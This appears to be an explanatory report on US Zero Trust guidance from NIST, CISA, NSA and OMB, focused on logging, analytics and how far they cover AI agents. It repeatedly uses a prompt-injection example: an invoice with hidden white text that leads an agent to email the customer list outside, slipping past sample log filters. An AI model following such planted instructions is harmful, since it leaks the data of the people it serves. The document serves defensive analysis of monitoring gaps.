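# Zero Trust monitoring and analytics for AI systems in NIST and NSA guidance

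## What Zero Trust is and who issues the US guidance

Zero Trust is an approach to computer security that checks each request for a file, database or service against current evidence, so a request that was granted earlier can later be refused. No user, device or program gets access merely because of its network location or who owns it. The older approach focused mostly on guarding the perimeter, the border between an organisation's own network and the internet. Attackers who got past it could move through the network with little to stop them.

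The idea behind Zero Trust predates the term. The US Defense Department worked on a design called "black core", which moved security from the network border to the individual transaction, and in 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicised the same idea as "de-perimeterisation". John Kindervag later coined the term Zero Trust while at the research firm Forrester. Most US guidance now draws on Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, issued in August 2020. It defines Zero Trust as a collection of ideas meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owners should regard as already compromised. Least privilege means that a requester gets only the access that the task needs.

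Rose and colleagues accept that the "uncertainty" in that definition cannot be eliminated. Because an organisation can never be sure who is on its network, it has to monitor the network continuously.

### One request, from laptop to database

Suppose a human resources employee opens the staff database from a work laptop. In one common arrangement, a small program on the laptop sends the request to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. The policy decision point consists of a policy administrator, which receives the request, and a policy engine, which evaluates the evidence, makes the decision and logs it. If the engine approves the request, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the laptop program and a gateway directly in front of the database. The laptop program and the gateway together form the policy enforcement point, which opens, monitors and closes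 the connection. Staff data flows only after the connection is open, and the policy administrator can cut it off later, for instance when the session times out or a security alert arrives.

The policy engine uses monitoring data along with the request itself, the permissions of the person or program making it, the rules for the database, and reports of attacks elsewhere. It receives data on whether the laptop's operating system is patched, whether unapproved software is present, and whether the machine has known flaws. It also receives logs of network traffic and access actions in real time or close to it. In a slower process, analysts use data from a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers security records in one place, to refine the access rules and warn of possible attacks.

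The policy engine decides whether to grant access using what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm, which also determines how much a requester's history counts. Some algorithms grant access only if every condition on a checklist holds. Others compute a weighted score and compare it with a threshold for the resource, so a middling score might allow someone to read a file but not change it. Either kind can be "singular", evaluating each request alone, or "contextual", also considering what the requester has done recently. If a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert. A singular algorithm may well allow every request, because the employee has permission to open each record.

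Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms, though they concede that an organisation's equipment may not support them. The engine has to keep a running record for every user and program, the enforcement points have to report behaviour back to it, and administrators should expect a tuning period in which the system denies access to people who should have it. Their claim that a contextual algorithm can mitigate an attacker who stays close to a normal set of requests looks too generous, because their own example catches an attacker who more than triples the usual volume. A thief with the employee's password and laptop who took 25 records a day would match the employee's usual pattern. Elsewhere in the publication, they acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can.

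The publication summarises the approach in seven tenets, two of which directly concern monitoring. Under the fifth, the organisation "monitors and measures the integrity and security posture of all owned and associated assets". Posture here means roughly how well protected a device or program currently is. The organisation may cut some or all of the connections of an asset that it finds to be subverted or vulnerable, or that it does not manage. Under the seventh, the organisation collects "as much information as possible" about its assets, network infrastructure and communications, and uses it to write and enforce better rules.

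"As much as possible" is a goal with no minimum requirement. The tenet doesn't list which events to log or specify how long to keep the records. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. Stored logs are a valuable target for attackers, who can use them to learn how the network is structured. Network traffic may contain private information about staff. Monitoring tools may also be unable to read much of the traffic, possibly most of it, leaving analysts to work from metadata such as source and destination addresses.

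### AI models and agents on the network

In most of the relevant guidance, an AI model is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that by itself can only respond to the text it receives. An AI agent is a system in which a model also chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A tool call is a single request by the agent to another program, for example to read a file or send a message. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies have written "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in new documents. The text of the order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

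In Zero Trust terms, an agent is a non-person entity, meaning anything other than a human that holds an identity on a network. Its tool call resembles the employee's request for the staff database, since both involve a requester, a resource and an access decision. The fit is imperfect, though, because the guidance is loose about how often that decision must be made. The NIST definition refers to decisions per request, while the third tenet grants access per session and allows that the check on the requester may have happened only "sometime recently". This does little harm when a person opens a few dozen records, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and one approval may cover them all unless its designers put an enforcement point in front of each tool. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind an enforcement point to an airport departure area, where everyone who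 has passed the security check is treated as trusted, and they want that space to be as small as possible.

Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them, shows why the size of that space matters. Someone might send a company an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the customer list to an outside address. An agent summarising invoices reads the instruction and makes the tool call. The agent's credentials are genuine, and it may well have permission to send mail. Rose and colleagues anticipated something of this kind in 2020, in a short passage on AI and other software agents that manage network security. They warned that an attacker who can interact with such an agent might trick it into granting access or performing a task on the attacker's behalf. They added that a software agent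 may face a weaker identity check than a human administrator does, such as a single digital key instead of two separate proofs.

That passage also conflates monitoring an AI system with using AI to monitor other systems, as the guidance often does. Monitoring an AI system means recording what a model reads, what it answers and what it does through its tools, then looking for signs of attack or malfunction. Using AI to monitor other systems means having a model sift their logs and traffic. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other. When Rose and colleagues suggest using machine learning to sort encrypted traffic into valid and possibly malicious, AI is doing the monitoring, and an organisation needs to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses an attack. When an agent reads invoices and sends mail, the AI is being monitored, and the organisation needs to know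 which records the agent leaves and under whose identity it acts. An agent that administers access rules belongs to both categories.

Policy language tends to blur the distinction further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises an executive order of June 2026 as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. That framing is broad enough to cover AI that defends a network, AI that has been subverted, and AI that an attacker uses.

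### Seven pillars or five

US agencies divide the work of Zero Trust into pillars, which are areas such as devices or data that different teams can work on at different speeds. They use two schemes, one from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and one from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian federal networks. CISA published the current version of its scheme in April 2023.

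| Area | Department of War | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Users and identities | Pillar | Pillar |
| Devices | Pillar | Pillar |
| Networks | Pillar | Pillar |
| Applications and workloads | Pillar | Pillar |
| Data | Pillar | Pillar |
| Automation and orchestration | Pillar | Cross-cutting capability |
| Visibility and analytics | Pillar | Cross-cutting capability |
| Governance | No separate pillar | Cross-cutting capability |

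Visibility and analytics covers collecting logs, analysing them, and using the results in access decisions. The two schemes differ less over its substance than the table suggests, because even as a separate pillar in the Department of War's scheme, it cuts across the others. The National Security Agency (NSA) writes guidance to accompany that scheme, and its *Visibility and Analytics Pillar* describes the pillar as a source of insight into behaviour and activity baselines "across all other ZT pillars". A baseline is the record of normal activity against which analysts compare new activity.

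A Department of War organisation has a list of visibility activities to complete, while a civilian agency that follows CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) rates its visibility in each of the five pillars and overall. Each rating is one of four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced or Optimal. For identities, an agency at the lowest stage collects activity logs and does some routine analysis by hand, while one at the highest stage uses automated analysis that includes behaviour. Because the pillars are rated separately, an agency can monitor its user accounts well and still know little about who is reading its data.

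CISA says its model does not cover the specifics of logging, monitoring and alerting, or recommend how best to use AI within Zero Trust. The model does list AI models, along with cloud servers and databases, as examples of virtual resources that agencies have to manage and track. At the Optimal stage, an agency also watches for unusual patterns in the creation and removal of virtual assets. This might reveal an unauthorised model, but it would not show what an authorised model does once it is running.

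### Who has to follow what

The legal force of this guidance depends on whose computers it is applied to. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, lists national security systems, Department of War information systems, and civilian federal information systems. National security systems are those the government uses for intelligence, military or classified work, so the first two groups overlap.

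The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires civilian agencies to protect their systems and makes NIST responsible for standards and minimum requirements. Special Publication 800-207 is a guideline under that act and is voluntary for organisations outside government. Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 then required agencies to plan for Zero Trust. In January 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-09, which gave civilian agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024 to meet specific goals. OMB covers logging in a separate memorandum. CISA describes its own model as a general guide and not "a strict set of requirements".

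CISA's model is voluntary, but in practice it has become a standard for measuring agencies' progress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the Zero Trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) reports that 17 of them had not fully addressed the OMB and NIST guidance GAO selected. Several of its 40 recommendations tell agencies to record how far their most valuable systems have progressed on CISA's scale. A day later, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, CISA's Greg Bird said that 90% of large civilian agencies had begun implementing Zero Trust. The two figures can both be right, since Bird counted agencies that had started and GAO checked what their plans contained. For monitoring AI, the most troubling gap GAO found is that the plans of several departments, including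 Energy and Agriculture, did not fully identify the actors on their networks. An agency can hardly judge whether an AI agent is behaving normally if it has no record of the agent.

These rules mostly do not bind private AI developers. CISA encourages companies to use its model, and NIST leaves the choice to them. Rose and colleagues also apply their tenets only to work done within an organisation or between partners, not to anonymous public services. On that reading, Zero Trust would cover a company's staff, servers and internal agents but not the visitors to its public chatbot.

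NIST's standards and guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. Instead, National Security Memorandum 8, a presidential directive, extends the requirements of Executive Order 14028 to national security systems and to other military and intelligence systems. The NSA, as National Manager for national security systems, explains how to implement the requirements. Its guidelines borrow heavily from NIST, so NIST's content reaches these systems without being binding on them. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) states that the guidelines are not "prescriptive or mandatory" and that organisations should tailor them.

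Congress also required the Department of War to produce a Zero Trust strategy, an architecture and implementation plans, under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, according to the department's inspector general (DoD OIG, *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance*, 2025). The strategy contains 152 activities, 91 of them at the "target" level, and the deadline falls in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 4 of 24 business programs had no plan for meeting it. Bird's statement that 20 of 24 major defence programs had "begun adopting" Zero Trust as of 2025 may well come from the same count, in which case the 20 are programs that had a plan, whether or not they had started to carry it out.

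## What the NSA and the Department of War require for monitoring

The Department of War's Zero Trust strategy has 152 activities, of which 91 are at the target level. The other 61 are at an advanced level, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026). The NSA's Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines of January 2026 divide the 91 target-level activities into three phases. The Discovery Phase, in which an organisation takes stock of what is on its network, has 14 activities. Phase One has 36 and Phase Two has 41, and the NSA released the guidelines for both on 30 January (NSA, 2026). The advanced activities belong to Phases Three and Four, for which the NSA said only that it might write guidelines later.

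Visibility and analytics is the seventh pillar. Its six capabilities, numbered 7.1 to 7.6, contain 18 activities, 12 of which are at the target level.

### Requirements and advice

NSA's *Capability 7.1* is a single web page that covers the 12 target-level activities and combines text from two agencies. The tables contain the Department of War's description of each activity, the activities that come before and after it, the expected outcomes and the end state. The NSA copied this text from the department's list as it stood on 18 March 2025 and corrected little more than grammar. Everything below the tables is the NSA's own advice, including long lists of tasks, and the NSA marks each list as optional.

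The DoD list, which uses the department's older name, gives components until 30 September 2027, the last day of fiscal 2027, to meet the requirements in the department's text. A component is a military department, agency, command or other part of the department. The list's definition does not include contractors, so neither half of the NSA's page appears to bind a defence company by itself. Some jobs fall to the "enterprise", the department's central leadership, which must, for instance, agree on a log format for all components to use.

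The Department of War applies its strategy to components that run national security systems, but says that the NSA sets the Zero Trust guidance for those systems. The NSA's guidelines take their outcomes from the department and leave the tasks optional. A component with a classified network therefore has a binding deadline from the department but, at least in these documents, no binding monitoring tasks from the NSA.

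This division matters for AI agents because the department's text is short. For log parsing, one of the most important activities here, it lists two outcomes: standard log formats across the department, and rules for each format. The NSA wrote the sample rules on which events to send to the SIEM and how to score behaviour, and a component can ignore them.

### The information sheet of May 2024

The NSA had already covered this pillar in an information sheet released on 30 May 2024, *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Visibility and Analytics Pillar* (NSA, 2024). Its six recommended actions match capabilities 7.1 to 7.6. Roza (2024) reproduced the executive summary in *NSA CSI* for members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In the summary, the NSA addresses national security systems, the department and the defence industry, and describes a move from detecting attacks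 by signatures (fixed patterns that identify known attacks) to detecting them by behaviour.

The 2026 guidelines did not replace the sheet. The NSA still lists it online among its *Zero Trust Cybersecurity Information Sheets*, and the NSA's primer to the guidelines includes it among the documents that practitioners should know. The sheet explains the pillar capability by capability, while the guidelines break the target-level activities into tasks. Capability 7.6 has no target-level activities, so the guidelines published in January 2026 contain no tasks for it, and the older sheet remains the NSA's more direct advice on that capability.

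### The 18 activities

The table lists each activity, the phase the NSA gave it, and the outcomes and dependencies the department set. Activity 1.6.1, which recurs in the last column, belongs to the user pillar. It consists of installing tools that monitor what users do, along with UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics), software that learns normal activity and flags departures from it.

| Activity | Phase | Expected outcomes | Depends on |
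|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1 Scale considerations | Discovery | Evaluate options for scaling; create or reuse a governance structure | None |
| 7.1.2 Log parsing | One | Standardise log formats; implement rules for each format | None |
| 7.1.3 Log analysis | Two | Identify activities to analyse; determine the risk level of events and traffic | None |
| 7.2.1 Threat alerting, part 1 | One | Write rules to correlate threats and to respond by type of asset | None |
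| 7.2.2 Threat alerting, part 2 | Two | Write rules for advanced threats, such as departures from a baseline | 7.2.1, 7.5.1 |
| 7.2.3 Threat alerting, part 3 | Three | Identify anomalies that should trigger action; implement a policy for them | 7.2.2, extended detection tools |
| 7.2.4 Asset ID and alert correlation | One | Identify all assets in the SIEM and link them to alerts | 7.1.2 |
| 7.2.5 User and device baselines | Two | Identify an approach to baselines | 1.6.1, 7.1.3, 7.3.2 |
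| 7.3.1 Analytics tools | One | Develop requirements; buy and install tools | 7.1.2 |
| 7.3.2 User baseline behaviour | Two | Establish what is normal; identify uses for machine learning | 1.6.1, 7.1.3 |
| 7.4.1 Baseline and profiling, part 1 | Two | Identify threat profiles; develop analytics for changing threats | 1.6.1, 7.1.3, 7.3.2 |
| 7.4.2 Baseline and profiling, part 2 | Three | Add smart devices and industrial equipment; extend analytics and individual profiles | 7.4.1 |
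| 7.4.3 UEBA baseline support, part 1 | Three | Detect anomalies with machine learning | 7.4.1 |
| 7.4.4 UEBA baseline support, part 2 | Three or Four | Detect anomalies with machine learning | 7.4.3 |
| 7.5.1 Threat intelligence, part 1 | One | Set policy; form teams; feed the SIEM; connect device and network controls | None |
| 7.5.2 Threat intelligence, part 2 | Two | Widen the teams and the set of enforcement points | 7.5.1 |
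| 7.6.1 AI-enabled network access | Three or Four | Let AI drive access to the network | 7.4.3, periodic authentication, rule-based access |
| 7.6.2 AI-enabled dynamic access control | Three or Four | Let AI drive access to resources | 7.6.1, continuous authentication |

The formal dependencies omit some of the order that the work requires. Log analysis has no listed predecessor, although logs must be collected before anyone can analyse them, and the NSA sensibly suggests finishing log parsing first. The NSA's advice on baselines is circular, since it suggests completing 7.2.5 and 7.4.1 each before the other. In the department's own text, 7.2.5 comes first, because components use its baselines to build the profiles in 7.4.1.

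### Logging all traffic

Under capability 7.1, components "collect and process all logs", including those from networks, data, applications, devices and users. They give these logs to a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks.

The work starts with activity 7.1.1, in which a component estimates how much monitoring capacity it needs now and will need later, including during an emergency. No other activity formally depends on this estimate. A component that adds AI agents after finishing this activity would do well to repeat it, because an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session could produce far more records than the employee it assists.

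Under Activity 7.1.2, the component ranks its log sources and collects from the most important first. The department's examples are firewalls, software that detects attacks on individual machines, Microsoft's Active Directory (a directory of accounts), switches and routers. At the end state, components "filter and forward all applicable log events to the SIEM", which is narrower than the earlier "all logs". The 2024 sheet, which NSA summarises as advice to log and analyse "relevant activity" centrally, was already closer to the narrower wording.

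The NSA warns that an overloaded SIEM becomes slow and expensive, so it suggests that the component and its incident response team agree on rules for what to forward. It lists failed authentication, privilege escalation (a user or program gaining more powerful permissions) and firewall denials as examples of what to include, and "routine successful logins" and low-severity debug messages as examples of what to exclude.

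These examples suit an attacker who guesses passwords or probes a firewall, but they work badly for an agent misled by hidden text. A SIEM that received only the events on the NSA's sample list would have no record of the attack on the invoice agent from the previous section, which reads an instruction in white text and mails the customer list to an outsider. The agent logs in to the mail system with its own valid credentials, so the filter drops that record as a routine successful login. It has permission to open both the invoice and the customer list, so no access fails and no privilege changes. It then sends the message through the approved mail server, so the firewall allows it.

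The NSA's list of events to leave out of the SIEM is an example, and the word "routine" leaves room to forward a login that looks odd. Events left out of the SIEM should still be recorded, because capability 7.1 calls for collecting all logs. An investigator might therefore find a login later in the mail server's own records, if those records still exist. In the same activity, the NSA advises components to prioritise logs of application activity and of access by users and non-person entities.

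That last piece of advice is in tension with the sample filter, as are several later activities. For baselines under 7.3.2, the NSA suggests looking at typical logon times and patterns of access to resources. Successful logins are the obvious source for logon times. In the NSA's scenario for capability 7.2, the SIEM detects an account trying to reach sensitive data outside working hours, which requires some record of what the account usually does. A component that copied the sample filter exactly would have to get its baseline data another way, such as by feeding the behaviour software directly from the original systems.

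Restoring successful logins would fix only part of the problem for agents, because one login can cover a whole session of tool calls. The security team would need a record of the message the agent sent, its recipient and the attached data to see the attack, and a record of what the agent had just read to explain it. Neither the department's examples of log sources nor the NSA's examples of events include these. A component may add them, but the two required outcomes don't oblige it to.

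### From logs to a risk score

In activity 7.1.3, the enterprise defines common user and device activities, and components rank them by risk. The end state is a "risk level for each user and device". The NSA suggests a score from 0 to 100. A score up to 30 is normal and needs no action, a score from 31 to 70 leads to a minor alert and a review, and a score of 71 or higher triggers an immediate response. Each component would set its own weights with the enterprise, so these numbers are examples rather than minimum requirements.

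The NSA's examples of high risk include repeated failed logins from unusual places, attempts to reach sensitive data without authorisation, network traffic that suggests data theft, and the unexpected disabling of logging. The misled invoice agent might trigger the data-theft rule if the customer list were large, but a small file sent to one address looks like ordinary mail. The NSA also recommends adding up signals over time, because one high-risk event may not lead to action, while several should prompt an investigation. This helps against an intruder who moves slowly through a network, but a prompt injection attack can be over after a single message.

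When a score is attached to a user or device, it is also unclear whose score an agent's actions should change. If the agent works under an employee's account, its mistakes raise the employee's score, and an automatic response could lock out someone who did nothing wrong. If ten agents share one service account (an account that a program uses), they also share a score, which may look normal even when one of them is misbehaving. The NSA suggests "identity stitching", which links several accounts belonging to the same person or program. But when an agent uses an employee's account, its actions need to be separated from the employee's, and the NSA sets no task for this under log analysis.

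### SIEM alerts and assets

Capability 7.2 covers turning the collected logs into alerts. In activity 7.2.1, the component writes rules for common threats such as malware and phishing. The NSA advises testing the rules with simulated attacks before relying on them. It also advises preparing playbooks, which are set responses to particular kinds of alert, and automating low-risk cases first.

Activity 7.2.2 adds outside intelligence about attackers and rules that trigger when behaviour departs from a baseline. The NSA proposes useful performance measures for this activity (the number of alerts, the false alarm rate, and the average times to detect and respond to an attack) but sets no targets for them. A component could therefore complete the activity whether it detects intruders in minutes or in months. At the advanced level, activity 7.2.3 feeds results from UEBA and user monitoring back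 into the alerts.

In Activity 7.2.4, the department wants every asset in the SIEM identified and matched to its alerts, because an alert is of little use to an analyst who can't tell which machine or program caused it. The NSA suggests attaching the asset's owner, importance, security condition and recent access. It also recommends narrow containment, such as revoking access to one resource, over a broad shutdown. For the invoice agent, the security team could remove its permission to send mail outside the organisation but let it keep reading invoices.

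In activity 7.2.5, the component decides how to build baselines for users and devices. The department's single outcome is that components "identify" an approach, which does not require a working baseline. The NSA goes much further, recommending that components give each user and non-person entity a unique identity, for example through a digital certificate, and a role based on approved functions. It also recommends comparing each one with peers in the same role and using a service that ties every action to the user or entity that performed it.

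This is probably the most useful advice in the pillar for anyone running AI agents. A certificate for each agent would end the confusion of shared accounts, and an agent that summarises invoices could have other invoice agents as its peers. But even with perfect attribution, the log would show only that the invoice agent sent the customer list, not whether the instruction came from an employee or a line of white text.

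### Learning what is normal

Capability 7.3, common security and risk analytics, has two activities. In 7.3.1, the enterprise sets minimum requirements for analytics tools that work across all the pillars, and components buy and install the tools. The department expects the tools to guide how security teams improve their monitoring and response. The NSA suggests judging tools by scale, ease of use, cost and how well they detect attacks, then testing them in trial scenarios before tuning the thresholds.

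Activity 7.3.2 uses those tools to separate normal from abnormal behaviour. The NSA recommends reviewing baselines at set intervals, because people's jobs change, and investigating the cause of an anomaly before acting on it. It also suggests training machine-learning models on past data "representative of a healthy environment". This is difficult under Zero Trust, which treats the network as already compromised. An organisation can't assume that last year's logs are clean, and a model trained on them could learn to treat an intruder's behaviour as normal.

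Capability 7.4 covers user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA). In activity 7.4.1, the component combines baselines, risk scores and outside intelligence into a threat profile for each user or entity. The department wants these profiles to help with compromised accounts, suspicious activity and insider threats, meaning people who misuse access they legitimately hold. The NSA adds that profiles should expire and be recalculated regularly. It also recommends sending them to the policy decision point, so that a high-risk user or program loses access automatically, and making these access changes auditable and reversible.

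The misled agent fits none of the department's three cases neatly. Its account hasn't been stolen, and its activity may not look suspicious. It most resembles an insider because it misuses access it legitimately holds, but its behaviour can change with each document it reads, unlike the habits of a single person. Experiments are needed to show how well behaviour analytics can cope with such changes.

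The remaining activities are advanced. In 7.4.2, components extend profiles to unmanaged devices, internet-connected gadgets and industrial equipment. In 7.4.3, they add machine learning, review its results and feed them back to improve detection. In 7.4.4, they pass those results to AI algorithms, and the department expects that eventually "UEBA operators are not part of the learning process". The outcomes listed for 7.4.3 and 7.4.4 are identical, so a component can't tell from them what more 7.4.4 requires. This may be an oversight. The department revised only the target-level activities in this edition and left the advanced ones for the next.

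### Threat intelligence

Under capability 7.5, components combine their own records with information about known attackers and their methods. In activity 7.5.1, the enterprise and components first agree on a policy. Each component then forms a threat intelligence team, sends common intelligence feeds to its SIEM, and connects those feeds to device and network controls such as antivirus software and firewalls. In activity 7.5.2, the component involves more of the people affected, adds private and controlled intelligence, and extends enforcement to tools such as UEBA.

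The NSA's examples of usable intelligence are internet addresses, domains, file hashes and attackers' techniques. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which lets software recognise an exact copy. Some of this intelligence is more useful than the rest against prompt injection. If the outsider's mail domain is already on a list, the SIEM could flag the message or a control could block it. The hidden instruction is much harder to match, because an attacker can easily reword it and any change to the invoice gives the file a new hash.

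The NSA also wants threat intelligence teams to test whether controls work, including by penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack the system. Planting a hidden instruction in a harmless invoice would fit this advice. A component would learn more about its monitoring of agents from that test than from another feed of internet addresses.

### Whether the text covers AI agents

The NSA's page for capabilities 7.1 to 7.5 does not mention AI agents. It describes AI as a tool for defenders, for instance in analytics that look for anomalies. In the department's capability list, "agent" appears under device management and means a small program that administrators install to manage a computer.

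AI agents could still count as non-person entities, since the NSA's primer includes software applications in that category. Many of the NSA's tasks cover non-person entities, including those on log collection, baselines, risk scores and threat profiles.

The department's wording is narrower. Its text for this pillar mentions non-person entities only in the stated benefits of capabilities 7.4 and 7.6, and its activities concern users, devices, assets and "subjects". A component could count an agent as a subject or an asset. It could also read "each user and device" literally, score only its staff and laptops, and consider log analysis complete.

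Even the NSA's broader tasks are often designed around people or machines. For log analysis, the NSA suggests the same baseline attributes for users and non-person entities: login locations, working hours and typical access patterns. An agent in a data centre may work all night from one location, so its location and hours would reveal little. Under 7.2.5, the NSA lists attributes for non-person entities that suit software better: network communication, installed software, expected workloads and interactions with other services. An unexpected call to the mail service might stand out against that baseline, but an unwanted message from an agent that sends mail all day would be harder to detect.

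The inventories have a similar slant. The NSA directs components to activity 2.1.1 for a list of non-person entities. That activity reviews tools that check the health of devices and is meant to produce a list of hardware and software. The list should include an agent that a component installed on its own servers, but it could easily omit one that an employee turned on inside a vendor's cloud service.

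The NSA's scenarios also centre on people. In those for capabilities 7.1 to 7.4, the SIEM or analytics software detects unusual activity on a human user's account, and in the scenario for 7.5 it identifies the methods of a known attack group. None of the scenarios covers a program with valid credentials that does the wrong thing because someone has given it misleading input.

### AI as the monitor

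The department describes capability 7.6, automated dynamic policies, as AI and machine-learning systems automatically updating security profiles and device settings, using continuous monitoring, risk scores and automated software patching. By "AI-enabled" access, the department means that AI helps decide who gets access, not that the access is for AI agents, although an agent could be among the requesters.

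In Activity 7.6.1, components use the department's common security profiles and software-defined networking, in which programs control how traffic flows, to make network access "AI driven based on environment analytics". The algorithms learn from data gathered in earlier activities. Activity 7.6.2 extends AI-driven access to all data, applications, assets and services, and its algorithms learn from the component's earlier rule-based access system. They also handle just-in-time access, which grants administrators extra permissions only when they need them, and just-enough administration, which limits those permissions to the task.

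Suppose an administrator asks at midnight to change a payroll database. Under a rule-based system, the policy decision point might check the administrator's role, the laptop's condition and whether there is an open repair request. An AI-driven system could also weigh the administrator's recent behaviour and the current level of attacks, then grant access for half an hour or refuse it. It could decide faster than a human reviewer and handle far more requests.

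Training a model on past decisions calls for more caution than the department shows, because the model may well learn the errors in them. If the old rules let every invoice agent send mail to any address, the training data will contain thousands of such messages, nearly all of them harmless, and the model may learn to keep allowing this. The department's outcomes for the two activities don't include a maximum error rate, human review of refusals or a record of why the AI made each decision.

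Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick software that manages access, and capability 7.6 would give such software authority over everything on the network. The department lists no outcome for monitoring the software itself. A component could apply the earlier activities to its own access AI by giving it an identity, logging its decisions and comparing them with a baseline. Capability 7.6 as written does not require this, and no component has to reach 7.6 by the 2027 deadline, which covers only the target level.

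### What happens inside applications

Practitioners' broader complaint about the guidelines is that checks on logins and networks miss much of what happens inside an application. In ITPro's *What security teams need to know about the NSA's new zero trust*, a practitioner named Soby argues that every application is itself a decision and enforcement point for users, integrations with other software, service accounts and agents. A mail service, for example, controls whether an account may forward messages, export a mailbox or let another program read the mailbox. A network gateway may detect only that the account connected.

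On this view, the main controls don't cover the place where the misled agent does its damage. The problem is worse when the agent, the mailbox and the customer list are all hosted by the same cloud provider, because the tool calls between them may never cross the organisation's own network. The NSA says that a Zero Trust organisation should go beyond basic telemetry and inspect traffic packet by packet. Packet inspection can reveal a good deal about traffic that the organisation carries and can decrypt, but it can't detect a transfer that stays inside the provider's data centre.

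The guidelines partly address this. Capability 7.1 explicitly covers application logs. According to Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026), the Discovery Phase already aims for visibility into applications, data and access activity as well as users and machines. For log analysis, the NSA suggests enriching records with application behaviour and data access patterns, and for threat intelligence it wants controls to work together across identity, device, network, application and data.

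The department's data and applications pillars go further. The data pillar includes monitoring files and databases and recording how people and programs access, share, change and use data. The applications pillar includes a gateway that assesses the security of the user, the device and the data before authorising access to a resource. A component that did all this thoroughly would see much of what Soby says is missing.

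The department and the NSA did not forget applications, so the complaint has more force as an objection to what they put first. The log sources the department names under 7.1.2 are mostly network equipment and account directories, and the controls it names under 7.5.1 protect devices and networks. A component can produce both of the outcomes listed for log parsing by standardising its log formats, writing a rule for each and forwarding its firewall denials, without sending its SIEM any record of an agent's tool calls.

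## The 2026 logging rules for civilian agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, sets the logging rules for civilian agencies. On 22 May 2026, its director, Russell Vought, replaced memorandum M-21-31 with M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). The new memorandum exempts national security systems and certain other systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, so it and the NSA's guidelines mostly apply to different networks. Unlike the NSA's optional tasks, it sets percentage targets with deadlines. But those targets are for hardware and software, and the memorandum contains nothing on monitoring AI systems.

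### Why OMB withdrew the 2021 rules

M-21-31 followed the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software. Several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The OMB memo, *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), gives agencies a table of required logs that runs to more than 30 pages and covers everything from login attempts to changes in a spam filter's dictionary.

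Agencies had to keep nearly every type of log for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can easily use it, and for 18 months in cheaper cold storage. The total was two and a half years if one period followed the other. Agencies also had to keep full packet captures, which are complete copies of network traffic, for 72 hours. Young ranked the logs by how much they help detect threats. The most useful were due by August 2022, the next two ranks by February 2023, and the rest by August 2023.

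GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the final logging deadline, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The reasons agencies gave GAO were too few staff, technical trouble with logging, and limits on sharing threat information. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) had already questioned the value of some of the data, pointing out that an agency was unlikely to notice a breach within 72 hours, so packet captures might not justify their cost.

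Vought justified the change mainly on storage grounds. He said that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, and that attackers were using automation and AI to move faster. This is a fair criticism of the retention periods, but it addresses only part of what agencies told GAO. Shorter retention saves money but doesn't add staff, although a shorter list of duties should ease the load on existing staff.

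M-26-14 requires an agency to keep its logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. This one-year minimum makes slow intrusions harder to investigate. A 2024 guide to event logging, published by Australia's cyber security centre with support from CISA, the FBI and the NSA, warns that identifying an incident can take up to 18 months, according to a legal summary co-written by Haq. After 18 months, an agency that kept only the minimum would have lost the first six months of records, including those showing how the attacker got in.

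Vendors' default settings may not meet even the new minimum. CISA announced that Microsoft had raised the default retention of its audit logs from 90 to 180 days to help agencies with M-21-31, but M-26-14 requires a year.

### What the logs have to make possible

Vought sets two objectives. The first is continuous event monitoring, which means watching the network in real time, flagging anomalies and responding promptly, usually from a security operations centre. The second is threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics, which means reconstructing what an attacker did after a known or suspected breach. Both apply to every information system run by an agency or on its behalf, including industrial equipment and internet-connected devices.

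Vought replaces Young's long table with a list of eleven activities that the logs must support. The right-hand column below applies each activity to the invoice agent from earlier sections, which reads a hidden instruction and mails the customer list to an outsider.

| Activity the logs must support | What the logs might show about the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Determine which identity performed an operation | The agent's account, or an employee's if they share one |
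| Determine network source, destination and session details | A connection to the approved mail server |
| Identify data accessed, modified or destroyed | The opening of the invoice and the customer list |
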